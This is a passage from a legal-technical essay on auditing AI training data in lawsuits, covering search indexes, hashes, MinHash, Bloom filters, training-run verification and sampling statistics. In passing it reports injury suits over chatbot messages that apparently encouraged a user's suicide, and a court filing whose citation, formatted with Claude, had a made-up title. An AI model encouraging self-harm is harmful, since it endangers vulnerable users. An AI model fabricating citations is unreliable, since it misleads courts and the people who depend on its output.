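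Infini-gram indexes a corpus by tokens instead of letters. It stores each token in two bytes and each starting position in five, so the index takes seven bytes per token. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a phrase in about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand.

Xu and colleagues made the index much smaller with a compressed structure called an FM-index, which biologists use to search genomes. The program sorts the suffixes as before, then writes down the character that comes just before each one. In English, suffixes that begin with "he" very often follow a "t", so the same characters cluster together and compress well. Because the program can reverse this rearrangement, it can discard the original text and rebuild any passage from the index. It also keeps only every 32nd starting position and works out the others as needed. The smaller index is slower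 to use. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character phrase took up to 25 seconds, and displaying a 3,000-character passage took up to 4.5 seconds.

A newer program, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), also finds phrases worded slightly differently from the search phrase. It represents each word as an embedding vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. The program builds candidate phrases one word at a time and drops any that don't occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a search for "olympics gold medalist" found 838 exact matches, and also found "olympic gold medalist", which occurs 95,816 times. But the program compares single words, so it doesn't recognise "U.S." and "United States" as equivalent.

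| Tool | What it finds | Tested on | Index size | Time to build | Search time | Index for 15 trillion tokens (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Words and phrases, with some flexibility | 4.8 trillion tokens (English part of the Apertus data) | 17 TB | 144 hours | Under 2 seconds (on 1.5 TB) | 52 TB |
| Infini-gram | Exact phrases | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 TB | 2 days | About 20 milliseconds | 105 TB |
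| Infini-gram mini | Exact phrases | 45.6 TB of text | 20 TB | 50 days on one server, or 19 hours on 75 | 0.4 to 25 seconds | 26 TB |
| SoftMatcha 2 | Phrases with similar wording | 1.4 trillion tokens | 22 TB | 54 hours | Usually under 0.3 seconds | 236 TB |

The estimates assume that an index grows in proportion to its corpus and that 15 trillion tokens fill 60 terabytes. A compressed index would then fit on a few solid-state drives inside an air-gapped machine. The developer could build it on its own servers and carry the drives into the room, where reviewers would get answers in seconds without a network connection. About 100 servers could build the index in 19 hours. At $13 an hour, a typical cloud price for a server of the size that Xu and colleagues used, the computing would cost roughly $20,000. For a corpus of 300 terabytes, the computing would cost about $100,000 and the index would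 take up 132 terabytes. Either cost is small compared with what a developer may spend assembling the data.

An index needs the same protection as the corpus, because anyone who copies a compressed index can rebuild the text. Indexing also gives the developer another chance to leave something out. If an engineer skips a batch of files, a search for a book in that batch returns nothing, as it would if the book were absent from the corpus. Reviewers can check for such gaps by opening some of the files in the directory and searching the index for a sentence from each.

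### Starting from the model's reply

A suffix array can also be used to trace a model's output back to matching text in its training corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models, across 4.6 trillion training tokens. For each position in a reply, the program takes the text from there to the end of the reply and looks it up in the sorted list. The full text is rarely there, but one of the two entries next to where it would be shares the longest possible opening with it, so a single lookup finds the longest match. The program then discards matches contained in longer ones, keeps the passages with the most unusual wording, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average reply of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds on a server with 64 processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state storage.

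In an injury suit, an expert could use a tool like this to check whether any sentences in a chatbot's messages to the person who died appear word for word in training data from, say, a forum that encourages suicide. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of a reply, because many documents may contain the same sentence and the model could have produced it without having seen any of them. The expert could still use a match to identify which dataset to look at, and the family's lawyers could then ask why the developer had kept it.

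### Why a search can miss text that is there

All of these methods need plain text, but developers often store data in other forms. Compression replaces repeated strings with short codes, so a book's title may not appear in the bytes of a compressed file that contains the book. Parquet files store each column of a table separately and usually compress it. JSON is readable text, but it puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside a passage and may write "é" as "\u00e9". A simple search for a line of dialogue then finds no matches, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the format may conclude that the book isn't there.

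Tokenized storage is harder to search. Training programs read tokens, so a developer may store its finished corpus as long rows of numbers. Reviewers then need the developer's tokenizer, the program that converts text to those numbers and back. They could convert a phrase to tokens and search for that sequence, but they might miss matches because a word often has a different number at the start of a line than after a space, and the first and last words of a phrase may split differently in another context. Converting the whole corpus back to text before building the index is safer, though it takes another full pass through the data. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by indexing the text's raw bytes. A protocol should name the tokenizer, because neither the Python packages on the Bartz list nor the promised description of the format would supply it if it were missing.

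Cleaning also changes the text. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers extract words from scanned pages, strip out headers, rejoin hyphenated words and standardise punctuation, all of which can make a book differ from its copy in the corpus. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, an exact search missed a passage from *The Hunger Games* because the corpus had a different style of quotation mark, but a second search that ignored capitals and punctuation found it. Both searches missed a passage from *Divergent* because other text from the web page interrupted it.

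Computer code is even easier to disguise. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on passages of more than 15 tokens once variables were renamed, because each new name broke the match.

Reviewers can make up for some of this by searching for several short, distinctive phrases from different chapters instead of one long passage, so that a change to one phrase doesn't affect the others. They can also use a program such as FindMyText, which looks for altered copies by comparing fingerprints of short word sequences. It searched 50 million web texts in under half a second.

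### Recordings and images

Text search is little help when the training corpus consists of music. In UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs, a New York suit over the music generator Udio, the company let the plaintiffs analyse its training files with Audible Magic, a commercial program that identifies recordings, according to a March 2025 filing that Rao and Crudo cite. Such programs reduce each recording to a compact pattern of its sound and compare it with the patterns of known recordings. The pattern usually survives a change of file format or some loss of quality. A new performance of the same song may produce a different pattern, so the method gives better evidence about recordings than about compositions.

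Listening to a million three-minute tracks would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A recognition program can compare the tracks automatically, but it needs a catalogue of known recordings to compare them against. If the review room is isolated, either the catalogue must be brought in or the patterns the program extracts from the tracks must be taken out, and the developer may reasonably regard those patterns as a list of what it trained on.

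For images, reviewers can start with the captions. Elazar and colleagues analysed the text accompanying the 2.3 billion images in LAION-2B-en, a dataset that the image generator Stable Diffusion drew on. That text was only 570 gigabytes, so a plain scan at 500 megabytes a second would take 19 minutes. Searching for a cartoon character's name would find every caption that names the character, but would miss pictures of the character captioned "birthday cake" or "my son's costume". To find those, reviewers have to compare the images themselves, for instance with the embedding vectors that the Midjourney order covers.

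### AI tools on protected material

A language model can read search results much faster than an expert can, but whether reviewers may use one depends largely on where it runs. Courts showed this in several 2026 disputes over ordinary documents. In March, the federal court in Kansas barred the parties in Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals from uploading any document they had received in discovery, confidential or not, to a public AI tool. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026), the court's concerns included the difficulty of getting information back once a provider has trained a model on it. The court also reasoned that parties would disclose more without that worry.

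Five days later, in Morgan v. V2X, the federal court in Colorado ruled that an AI provider given confidential material must not train on it, must restrict its disclosure to others and must be able to delete it on request. The court also made one party name the AI tool it had used. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* explains that both courts left room for closed systems that meet such conditions.

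On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that a litigant had submitted confidential files to an AI agent by giving it access to the folder that held them, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark suit by Airbnb, had let OpenAI's Codex, an agent that can open files on its own, work in a folder on his hard drive containing Airbnb's confidential documents. He argued that he had never uploaded anything. The protective order had required him to certify in writing beforehand that he could delete the material from the tool, and he had admitted that he could not vouch for the provider's backups. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban it from the rest of the case.

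These rulings don't bind the judges in the training-data suits, but the reasoning in Airbnb's case would apply easily to a corpus that has left the developer's control. If an expert for the studios suing Midjourney gave an outside AI agent access to their copy of the training data, a judge could find that the expert had submitted the whole corpus to the agent's provider. The risk is smaller in the Bartz room, where the computer has no internet connection. But Anthropic sends approved excerpts electronically to the reviewers' lawyers, and an AI agent on a law firm's computer could open those.

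A model that runs inside the review environment avoids most of these problems, because the text never reaches an outside provider. Reviewers could use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The Bartz clause on additional software also covers "files", which could include model weights, although Anthropic could object. The secured computer might also be able to run only a small model.

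Such a model would not replace an index. At 10,000 tokens a second on one server, it would need more than 47 years to read 15 trillion tokens. If an index search first picked out a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, the model could read them in about 28 hours.

Copyright plaintiffs would gain less from this than injury plaintiffs. Word matching already finds most copied passages, and searching by general meaning can mislead. In a deliberately difficult test on Wikipedia articles, Olsen and colleagues found that an embedding search almost always ranked reworded articles above texts containing a copied passage. But an expert in a suicide case is looking for an idea, such as that death would be a relief, which people can express in many different ways. A model could go through every passage that mentions suicide and separate those that encourage it from those that try to prevent it. It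 would make mistakes in both directions, so the expert would have to check some of the passages it rejected as well as those it selected.

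## Hashes: finding a work and proving which files were used

Two people can check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes, without showing each other the file. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 64 letters and digits whatever the size of the file. The SHA-256 code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces an unrelated-looking code that begins with ef537f25. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

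If a file in the review environment has the same hash as a publisher's file, the two are identical. If the hashes differ, the files might differ in every word or by a single space. *CMASS* (2026), which examines a public web corpus, gives an example of two texts that look the same on screen but differ by one byte of white space, so an exact comparison treats them as different. A novel that a developer has extracted from an e-book will hardly ever match the publisher's file.

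### Matching text that has changed

The simplest remedy is to normalize the text, which means removing trivial differences before computing the hash. The recipe in *CORTEX* (2026), which covers cleaning web text, converts variant forms of a character into one, merges spaces and line breaks, and deletes invisible characters. The recipe in *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a German academic web corpus, also changes capitals to lower case and removes punctuation and accents, so both versions of the fox sentence have the same hash. Both sides have to apply the same steps in the same order, or their hashes will differ even where the words match.

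Normalization can't repair a missing page or a misread word. To tolerate such errors, a program can hash short overlapping sequences of words instead of whole documents. The fox sentence contains five sequences of five words. If someone changes "lazy" to "sleepy", two of them change and three still match. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Here it is 3 out of 7, or 0.43. Longer texts tolerate more changes. A 1,000-word article with 20 scattered changes still has a similarity of about 0.82 to the original, though with 100 changes it falls to about 0.33.

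Storing a hash for every sequence takes about as much space as the text itself. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, needs far less. The program hashes all the sequences in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Two documents have the same smallest value only if they share the sequence that produced it. The probability that their smallest values match equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating the process with, say, 100 different hash functions reduces any document to 100 numbers. The share of hash functions that give both documents the same number is an estimate of their similarity. An estimate near 0.5 from 100 numbers is typically off by about 0.05, according to the error formula in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026).

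Comparing every pair among billions of documents would still take too long. The program therefore divides the 100 numbers into 20 bands of five and picks out a pair of documents only if all five numbers agree in at least one band. If two documents have similarity s, each number agrees with probability s and a whole band agrees with probability s⁵. The probability that no band agrees is (1 − s⁵)²⁰, so the program picks out the pair with probability 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰.

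At a similarity of 0.8, each band has about a 33% chance of matching, and the program catches 99.96% of pairs. At 0.3, each band's chance is 0.24%, and the program catches about 5% of pairs. The program would almost certainly find the article with 20 changed words but would miss the one with 100 changed words more than 90% of the time.

The choice of bands greatly affects how many copies a search finds. *RefinedGAW* uses 14 bands of eight, which catch 56% of pairs at a similarity of 0.7, whereas 20 bands of five catch about 97%. Looser settings also produce more false candidates. Even with the strict bands in *RefinedGAW*, only 19% to 67% of the candidates, depending on the corpora compared, had a true similarity of 0.8 or more. The programs in *SomaliWeb v1* and *CMASS* therefore check each candidate against the full sets of word sequences. Reviewers need to do the same, which requires access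 to the text.

Even two programs with the same bands can group duplicates differently. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) compares two such programs on 5.8 million Armenian documents. One split the text into five-word sequences and the other into 30-character sequences. They marked 22.4% and 23.5% of the documents as duplicates, but on a sample of 100,000 documents, the second program reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's groups exactly. So two experts could agree on the amount of duplication and still disagree about which documents are copies of each other.

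### Finding a passage inside a longer file

MinHash compares whole documents, so it is bad at finding a work inside a larger document. If a web page of 10,000 words contains a complete 1,000-word article, the similarity between the page and the article is only about 0.1, and 20 bands of five hash values would catch about one such pair in 5,000.

One answer is to compare paragraphs. The pipeline in *Institutional Books* (2026), which cleans the text of scanned books, computes a 128-bit code called a simhash for each paragraph. Similar paragraphs get codes that differ in only a few bits, and the program counts two as duplicates if no more than five bits differ. To find these pairs, it splits each code into six parts. Five differing bits can affect at most five parts, so duplicates must match exactly in at least one, and the program can look up paragraphs that share a part. The pipeline found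 duplicates among 1.4 billion paragraphs this way with 48 gigabytes of memory.

A Bloom filter is even more compact. It is a long row of bits that all start at zero. For each piece of text, several hash functions each compute a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to one. To test a new piece, the program computes its positions with the same functions and checks those bits. If any bit is zero, the piece was never added. If all are one, the piece is probably in the corpus, although other pieces may have set those bits by coincidence.

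In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built such a filter for the Pile, a public training corpus. They cut the text into consecutive 50-character pieces and stored only the filter, which was 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data. Building it took 12 hours on one machine. To test a passage, the program checks the 50 characters starting at each position. Any unaltered passage of at least 99 characters from the corpus must contain a complete piece, so the program will find a match.

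Their filter reports a false match about once in 1,000 tests, so a novel of 500,000 characters would produce about 500 false matches. But a true copy produces about 10,000 matches, spaced exactly 50 characters apart. The odds of three false matches in a row at that spacing anywhere in the novel are about one in 2,000. At the same density, a filter for a 60-terabyte corpus would take up about two terabytes, less than a tenth the size of the smallest search index for the same text. It would not show reviewers the surrounding text or identify the file a match came from.

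Developers have already published filters like this. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a 26-gigabyte filter that the makers of a code-writing model put online with a full search index. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) uses a 90-gigabyte filter for a 68-terabyte code corpus to check whether a model was trained on the faulty or the corrected version of a piece of code.

### Images and recordings

An image's bytes change whenever someone resizes it or saves it in another format, so a cryptographic hash misses most copies. A perceptual hash records roughly what the image looks like. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, divides it into parts and measures each one. Two images match if their measurements are close enough. Music recognition programs, such as the one the Udio plaintiffs used, apply the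 same principle to sound.

Someone has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. In 2025, Amazon compared public web data with hashes of known child sexual abuse images before training on it. It detected 1,098,047 possible matches, removed them all and reported them, but human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, making the other 99.6% false positives. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold. That makes sense for a safety filter, since wrongly removing an image does little harm. An expert who used the same threshold to count a studio's pictures in training data would overstate the count by a factor of about 250.

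Finding no match is also limited evidence, because the program can recognise only the images on its list, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out. In an injury suit, the records of such a scan could matter more than the hashes, because they would show which images the developer looked for, which it found and whether it removed them.

### A list of hashes in place of the corpus

Rao and Crudo, of the law firm Sterne Kessler, propose that a developer could avoid producing raw training data by generating hashes or an index for all the works in it. The plaintiff would compare its works with the list. This could greatly reduce the volume of data produced. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each, would need 15 billion SHA-256 hashes, which fit in 480 gigabytes. The developer may already have computed similar hashes, because deduplication programs often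 hash every document.

How much the plaintiff could prove would depend on the method.

| Method | What a match shows | What a non-match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash of a file | The files are identical | A copy with any difference at all |
| Hash of normalized text | The texts are the same apart from the differences the recipe removes | A copy with a missing, added or misread word |
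| MinHash | The documents probably share much of their wording | A heavily altered copy, or a passage in a longer document |
| Bloom filter | The corpus almost certainly contains the passage, if several neighbouring pieces match | A copy with frequent small changes |
| Perceptual hash | The images or recordings are probably alike | A heavily edited copy, or a new performance of a song |

The proposal works best for showing that a work is present. A list of whole-document hashes could identify unaltered copies with almost no effort, but a developer could not fairly use it to argue that a book is absent. The party that chooses the normalization can also affect the result. A developer that hashed raw files would report few matches, even if it had trained on every book in the case. At a minimum, the reviewers should receive the program that made the hashes, test it on their own works, and have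 the right to open a sample of the files, including some that did not match.

A developer also has to know which works its datasets contain before it can list them. In Kadrey, Meta had a list of titles for Books3, a collection of pirated books, but told the court that it knew of no such list for its other datasets, according to the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 366* (2025). Meta could have hashed the documents in those datasets, but one document may hold half a novel or 20 short stories, so a hash may not correspond to a single work.

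A hash list can also reveal information about the corpus. Marone and Van Durme suggest that developers of closed models could release a Bloom filter without revealing their exact data, though they accept that someone could test guesses against it. A rival could download the same public web pages, test each one and learn which the developer had kept, and that selection is much of the trade secret. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) found that perceptual hashes can reveal something of the original image. A hash list should therefore stay under the same protective order as the data.

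### What the Kadrey order held

Rao and Crudo cite Kadrey v. Meta to support their proposal. They argue that documentation of how Meta built its datasets was enough for the court to decide that the plaintiffs did not need some of the raw data. They date the order to September 2024, but Magistrate Judge Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued it on 8 January 2025, and a public version followed on 17 January as docket entry 399.

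The order is narrower than their summary suggests. It covers only data used after pretraining, and Meta had already produced its pretraining datasets. Hixson ordered Meta to produce the finished datasets on intellectual property. He also ordered it to declare within seven days whether it had used some fine-tuning data that a witness had described for the same purpose, and to produce that data if it had. He refused to order production of the raw material behind these sets because it would be disproportionate, relying on Meta's published papers, which described extensive cleaning and millions of rejected examples.

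The order does not mention hashes or an index. It supports the idea that good records of filtering can help a developer resist a demand for raw data, but it does not support withholding a pretraining corpus and supplying hashes instead.

Hixson also rejected Meta's argument that any books in the fine-tuning data merely repeated what was in the pretraining data it had produced. He replied that further copies could be further infringements. A hash list with one entry for each distinct text would hide those copies.

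Two other rulings in the case bear on how to report a match. Meta had admitted only that its datasets contained "some text from" the plaintiffs' books, and claimed a fuller answer would require a word-by-word comparison. Hixson, of the Northern District of California, called this a false dichotomy and suggested answers such as "substantially all" or "about half" of a book. Hashes of short passages suit this kind of answer because an expert can count how many of a book's passages match.

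Meta refused to admit that particular books were in its data because it lacked the copies filed with the US Copyright Office. In the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2024), Judge Hixson found this objection frivolous. A protocol can prevent a similar argument over hashes by naming the edition that both sides will use for comparison.

The plaintiffs in Bartz needed to match books on a larger scale. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and it objected that identifying them would be a "litigation nightmare", as Judge Alsup recounts in the *Order on Class Certification*. The plaintiffs' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed computing several hashes across each claimant's book and comparing them, individually and in groups, with hashes from Anthropic's files. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) objected that this would require an electronic copy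 of every claimant's book.

The pirate libraries' own catalogues made the task easier, though few web corpora come with one as good. According to the law firm Benesch, the catalogues contained hashes as well as titles and authors, and the judge left Books3 out of the class partly because it had less of this information. The settlement that won final approval in July 2026 covers books on an agreed Works List (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

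### What cleaning destroys

A hash list of the finished corpus omits everything the developer removed while building it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that deleting exact duplicates cut the number of documents by 66%, to 12.7 billion. Two more rounds, which removed near-duplicates and repeated passages, left 9.7 billion, roughly a quarter of the original number. If 40 websites had carried the same article, a plaintiff might find one copy, under the address of an unfamiliar site, and the finished corpus would not show how many copies the developer had collected.

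The last round also cut repeated passages out of the documents that remained, so a document that was once an exact copy of a work would no longer match the work's hash. Splitting documents causes a similar problem. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training program that joins documents end to end and cuts the result into consecutive windows of 4,097 tokens. If a developer keeps only windows like these, the hash of a stored record will not match the hash of any whole document.

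Reviewers can ask for hashes from each stage, or for records of what each stage removed. In an injury suit, a family could use such records to show that a developer had collected thousands of copies of a pro-suicide post and that its program had removed only the duplicates and kept one copy.

### Proving that these are the right files

Finding a book in the review environment proves little if the developer trained on different files. Hashes can help with this too, because changing even one bit of a file changes its hash. If a manifest lists the hash of every file, reviewers can recompute the hashes and detect any file altered, added or removed since the developer made the manifest. The hashes for 260,000 files, about the number that Stability AI delivered to the artists, would take only eight megabytes. Recomputing them requires one full pass through the data.

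A program can condense the manifest into a single code called a Merkle root. It hashes the files' codes in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results until one code is left. Changing any file changes the root. The developer can also prove that one file belongs to the set by supplying a chain of codes that links the file to the root, about 34 codes for a set of 15 billion documents.

A manifest can show only that files have not changed since it was made. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2023, receives a complaint in 2024 and makes its first manifest in 2025. If an employee deleted a folder of pirated books in 2024, every hash in the manifest would still match. A sworn declaration of completeness, such as the one Midjourney must provide, addresses this gap because a knowingly false declaration is perjury.

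A commitment made during training is much stronger. The developer sends the root to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, without disclosing anything about the data. It cannot later make a different set of files match that root, but it could still register several roots and reveal only the most convenient one, so each commitment should also name the model. For models already in litigation, reviewers may have to rely on ordinary records from the time, such as storage logs, backups, and checksums that the cloud service computed when the files arrived.

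The developer's choice of what to hash also matters. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that starts from a Merkle root of document identifiers. Each later entry records the documents used in a training step and a commitment to the resulting weights, and the program chains the entries together by hash, as in some access logs. But if the identifiers are only labels, the developer could change a document without changing the root, so a commitment for use in court should cover the documents' contents.

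Developers can also hash checkpoints, the copies of the weights they save during training. If the developer recorded a hash when it released a model, an expert can confirm that the model in the review environment is the one the public used. This matters most in injury suits, because a company may update a chatbot several times over the course of one person's conversations with it.

Matching hashes for the data and the weights don't prove that the weights were trained on that data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says that a valid hash alone does not certify execution. To establish the link, someone has to examine the training itself.

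### Checking the training run

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to check parts of it. In a 2021 scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns the training between some of those checkpoints. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could forge records that passed this check for less than the cost of honest training.

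*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder problem, in which the proof of which data was used must be reliable even if the trainer has substantial resources to forge it. In the paper's method, the trainer combines the hashes of all the documents into a seed, which a public random-number generator uses to produce the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one document changes the entire order, which makes it hard for the trainer to construct a false dataset that leads to the same model.

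The verifier then checks whether a checkpoint shows signs of training on the data the trainer claims to have just used. A language model predicts a text better just after training on it, and the effect fades over time. If the checkpoint shows no such improvement on the claimed data, the record is suspect. On GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, this check exposed records that joined two separate training runs and records that omitted some of the claimed data. When the verifier tested 1% of the data, these checks added 1.3% to the computation required for training, not counting any intervals the verifier repeated.

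The memory test failed when the trainer secretly added data, because a verifier can't test a text it doesn't know about. Repeating the affected training interval revealed the addition, but the verifier had to choose the right interval. Choi and colleagues concluded that their method could not yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only a small amount of text. Unlike their verifier, a copyright plaintiff knows which book to test. If the developer kept its checkpoints, her expert could check whether the model suddenly got better at predicting the book between two of them. The researchers did not try this, and the signal from one book might be too weak to rely on.

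Repeating part of a run on different hardware also produces slightly different weights, and therefore a completely different hash, even if the repetition is honest. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the order affects the total because computers round the result of each addition. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first and then adding the 8 to 1,000 would give 1,010.

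Donaghy and colleagues removed this variation by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can repeat any step of OPEN-1B's training on an ordinary processor or graphics card, get exactly the same bits, and check them against a published hash. This is the strongest evidence in this research, but training took about five times as long as with ordinary software on the same 48 processors, and nearly seven times as long with every step hashed. The model has 1.6 billion weights, far fewer than large commercial models, and few developers would accept a fivefold increase in training time for those.

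Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept small differences instead. They measure how much honest repetitions vary between processors, set a limit, and treat anything beyond it as a deviation. The trainer commits to its records before learning which intervals the verifier will repeat. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limit, whereas that attack defeated both proof of learning and the memory test in at least one setting. The checks added 14.3% to the computing cost and wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals. The method is for fine-tuning, and it exposes the data to the verifiers during a dispute, so a court would have to run it inside a review environment. (Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid that exposure, but generating them for a large training run is still very expensive.)

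Checking random steps works well for catching a trainer who cheated throughout, but it is likely to miss a single false step. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps has a 41% chance of finding at least one false step if there are 10, but only a 5% chance if there is one. They tried to improve the odds by checking unusual steps more often. The unusual steps included 9 of the 15 in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. Their method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests and increased it by 38% in another.

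The odds are far worse for a single book. If a developer trained for a million steps and an undisclosed novel appeared in one of them, repeating 10,000 random steps would have a 1% chance of finding it. These audits are more promising for a fine-tuning run of a few thousand steps, such as one that taught a chatbot how to answer users in distress, because an expert might be able to repeat the whole run.

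Nearly all of these methods require the developer to save the right records while training the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips could occasionally store a signed hash of the weights held in their memory, which would be harder for the developer's staff to falsify. For a model trained without such measures, reviewers can ask for the checkpoints, the training code and the log of which data the program loaded at each step. If the developer has kept all three, an expert can rerun selected intervals of training and check whether the results come close to the saved checkpoints. Otherwise, the link between the files and the model depends on the testimony of the engineers who trained it.

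## Sampling: how much must be examined

Reviewers can use a random sample of a training corpus or of chat logs to estimate how common something is, but seldom to find out whether a particular item is in the full set. Random checks of a training run have the same strength and weakness.

If a corpus contains a billion documents and the reviewers draw five million at random, each document has a 0.5% chance of being drawn. If the corpus includes a single copy of a novel, the reviewers will miss it 199 times out of 200. With 100 copies, the chance of drawing at least one rises to 39%, and it takes almost 600 copies to reach 95%. But the same sample is far larger than needed to estimate how much of the corpus is in French. If the true share were 3%, the estimate would nearly always fall within 0.02 percentage points of it.

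A reviewer with a working index should therefore search for the novel. Sampling is more useful when a person must read and judge each item, or when the records are private or compressed and reviewers can't search them all.

### What it means to find nothing

If a share p of all documents are hits, the chance that n random draws include no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a small p, that chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So reviewers who find no hits in n draws can say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below 3/n. With five million draws, the limit is 0.6 per million, so a corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to 600 hits.

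OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on a result of this kind. OpenAI's expert picked 710 of the news publishers' works at random, gave GPT models prompts about them, and found no regurgitation (word-for-word repetition of training text) in more than 68,000 outputs. By the 3/n rule, the regurgitation rate for such outputs is below about one in 23,000. But the expert collected about 96 outputs per work, and outputs about the same article are hardly independent. If we count works instead of outputs, zero out of 710 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.4%. If the publishers assert 10.8 million works, that rate would mean up to about 45,000 regurgitated works.

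The result also depends on the prompts. According to the same brief, experts for The Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis tried more than 250 million prompts, some on non-public models or with special settings, and extracted parts of just under 2.6% of those publishers' works. If the same share held for the 710 works, about 18 could have yielded text, but OpenAI's expert extracted text from none. His result is decent evidence about the prompts he chose but weak evidence about what a determined user could extract.

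### How the Concord court chose five million

Concord v. Anthropic produced the most detailed public ruling on sample size. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics and asked for records of users' prompts to its chatbot, Claude, and Claude's replies. In March 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered a "statistically significant" sample of the hundreds of millions of records dated 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. Strictly, statisticians use that phrase for test results. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, took the judge to mean a representative sample large enough to estimate how often users asked for lyrics.

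Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal*, worked out the size from a standard formula:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

Here n is the number of records, p is the expected share of hits, E is the margin of error as a fraction of p, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Over many random samples, the estimates of p have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to pE and solving for n gives the formula.

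Both sides accepted 95% confidence and a rate of 0.00006, or 60 lyric requests per million records, although the publishers accepted the rate only for the sake of argument. They disagreed about E, for which Anthropic proposed 25% and the publishers 5%.

| Sample | Records | Expected lyric requests | Margin of error | Likely range of estimates if the true rate is 60 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
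| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | 60 | 25% | 45 to 75 |
| The court's order | 5 million | 300 | 11.3% | 53 to 67 |
| The publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5% | 57 to 63 |

With a 5% margin, the formula actually gives 25.6 million records. The publishers' expert may have applied the usual correction for a finite dataset, which would reduce that to 24.5 million if Anthropic held about 570 million records.

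For rare events, the formula for the margin reduces to 1.96 divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. Five million records at 60 per million give 300 expected hits, so the margin is 1.96 divided by 17.3, or 11.3%. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), issued on 23 May, uses this margin. Judge van Keulen probably chose five million records first and calculated the margin from that number, which would explain why it isn't a round figure. She had some latitude, because the publishers' expert testified that anything from 5% to 25% could be acceptable and Chen put the range at 10% to 50%.

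In paragraph 9 of the declaration, Chen defended the 25% margin as widely accepted and cited an article with a made-up title and authors who had never worked together. Anthropic's lawyers said they had used Claude to format the citation. The citation linked to a real article, so the judge considered the error less serious than it had first appeared, but the lawyers had also missed it when they checked the citations by hand. The judge struck the paragraph and wrote that the episode damaged the credibility of the whole declaration, which was a factor in her decision.

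The parties also argued about whether one million was too small a fraction of the records. Anthropic was right that the fraction hardly matters. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, and a sample of five million is almost as precise for 50 billion records as for 500 million.

The publishers' better argument, in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), was that a single assumed rate was too crude because some important events were much rarer than lyric requests in general. If something happens once in ten million records, a sample of five million has a 39% chance of including at least one example, while a sample of 24.5 million has a 91% chance. Anthropic replied that the publishers had alleged "literally millions" of records containing the word "lyric" and were now treating lyric requests as if they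 were extremely rare.

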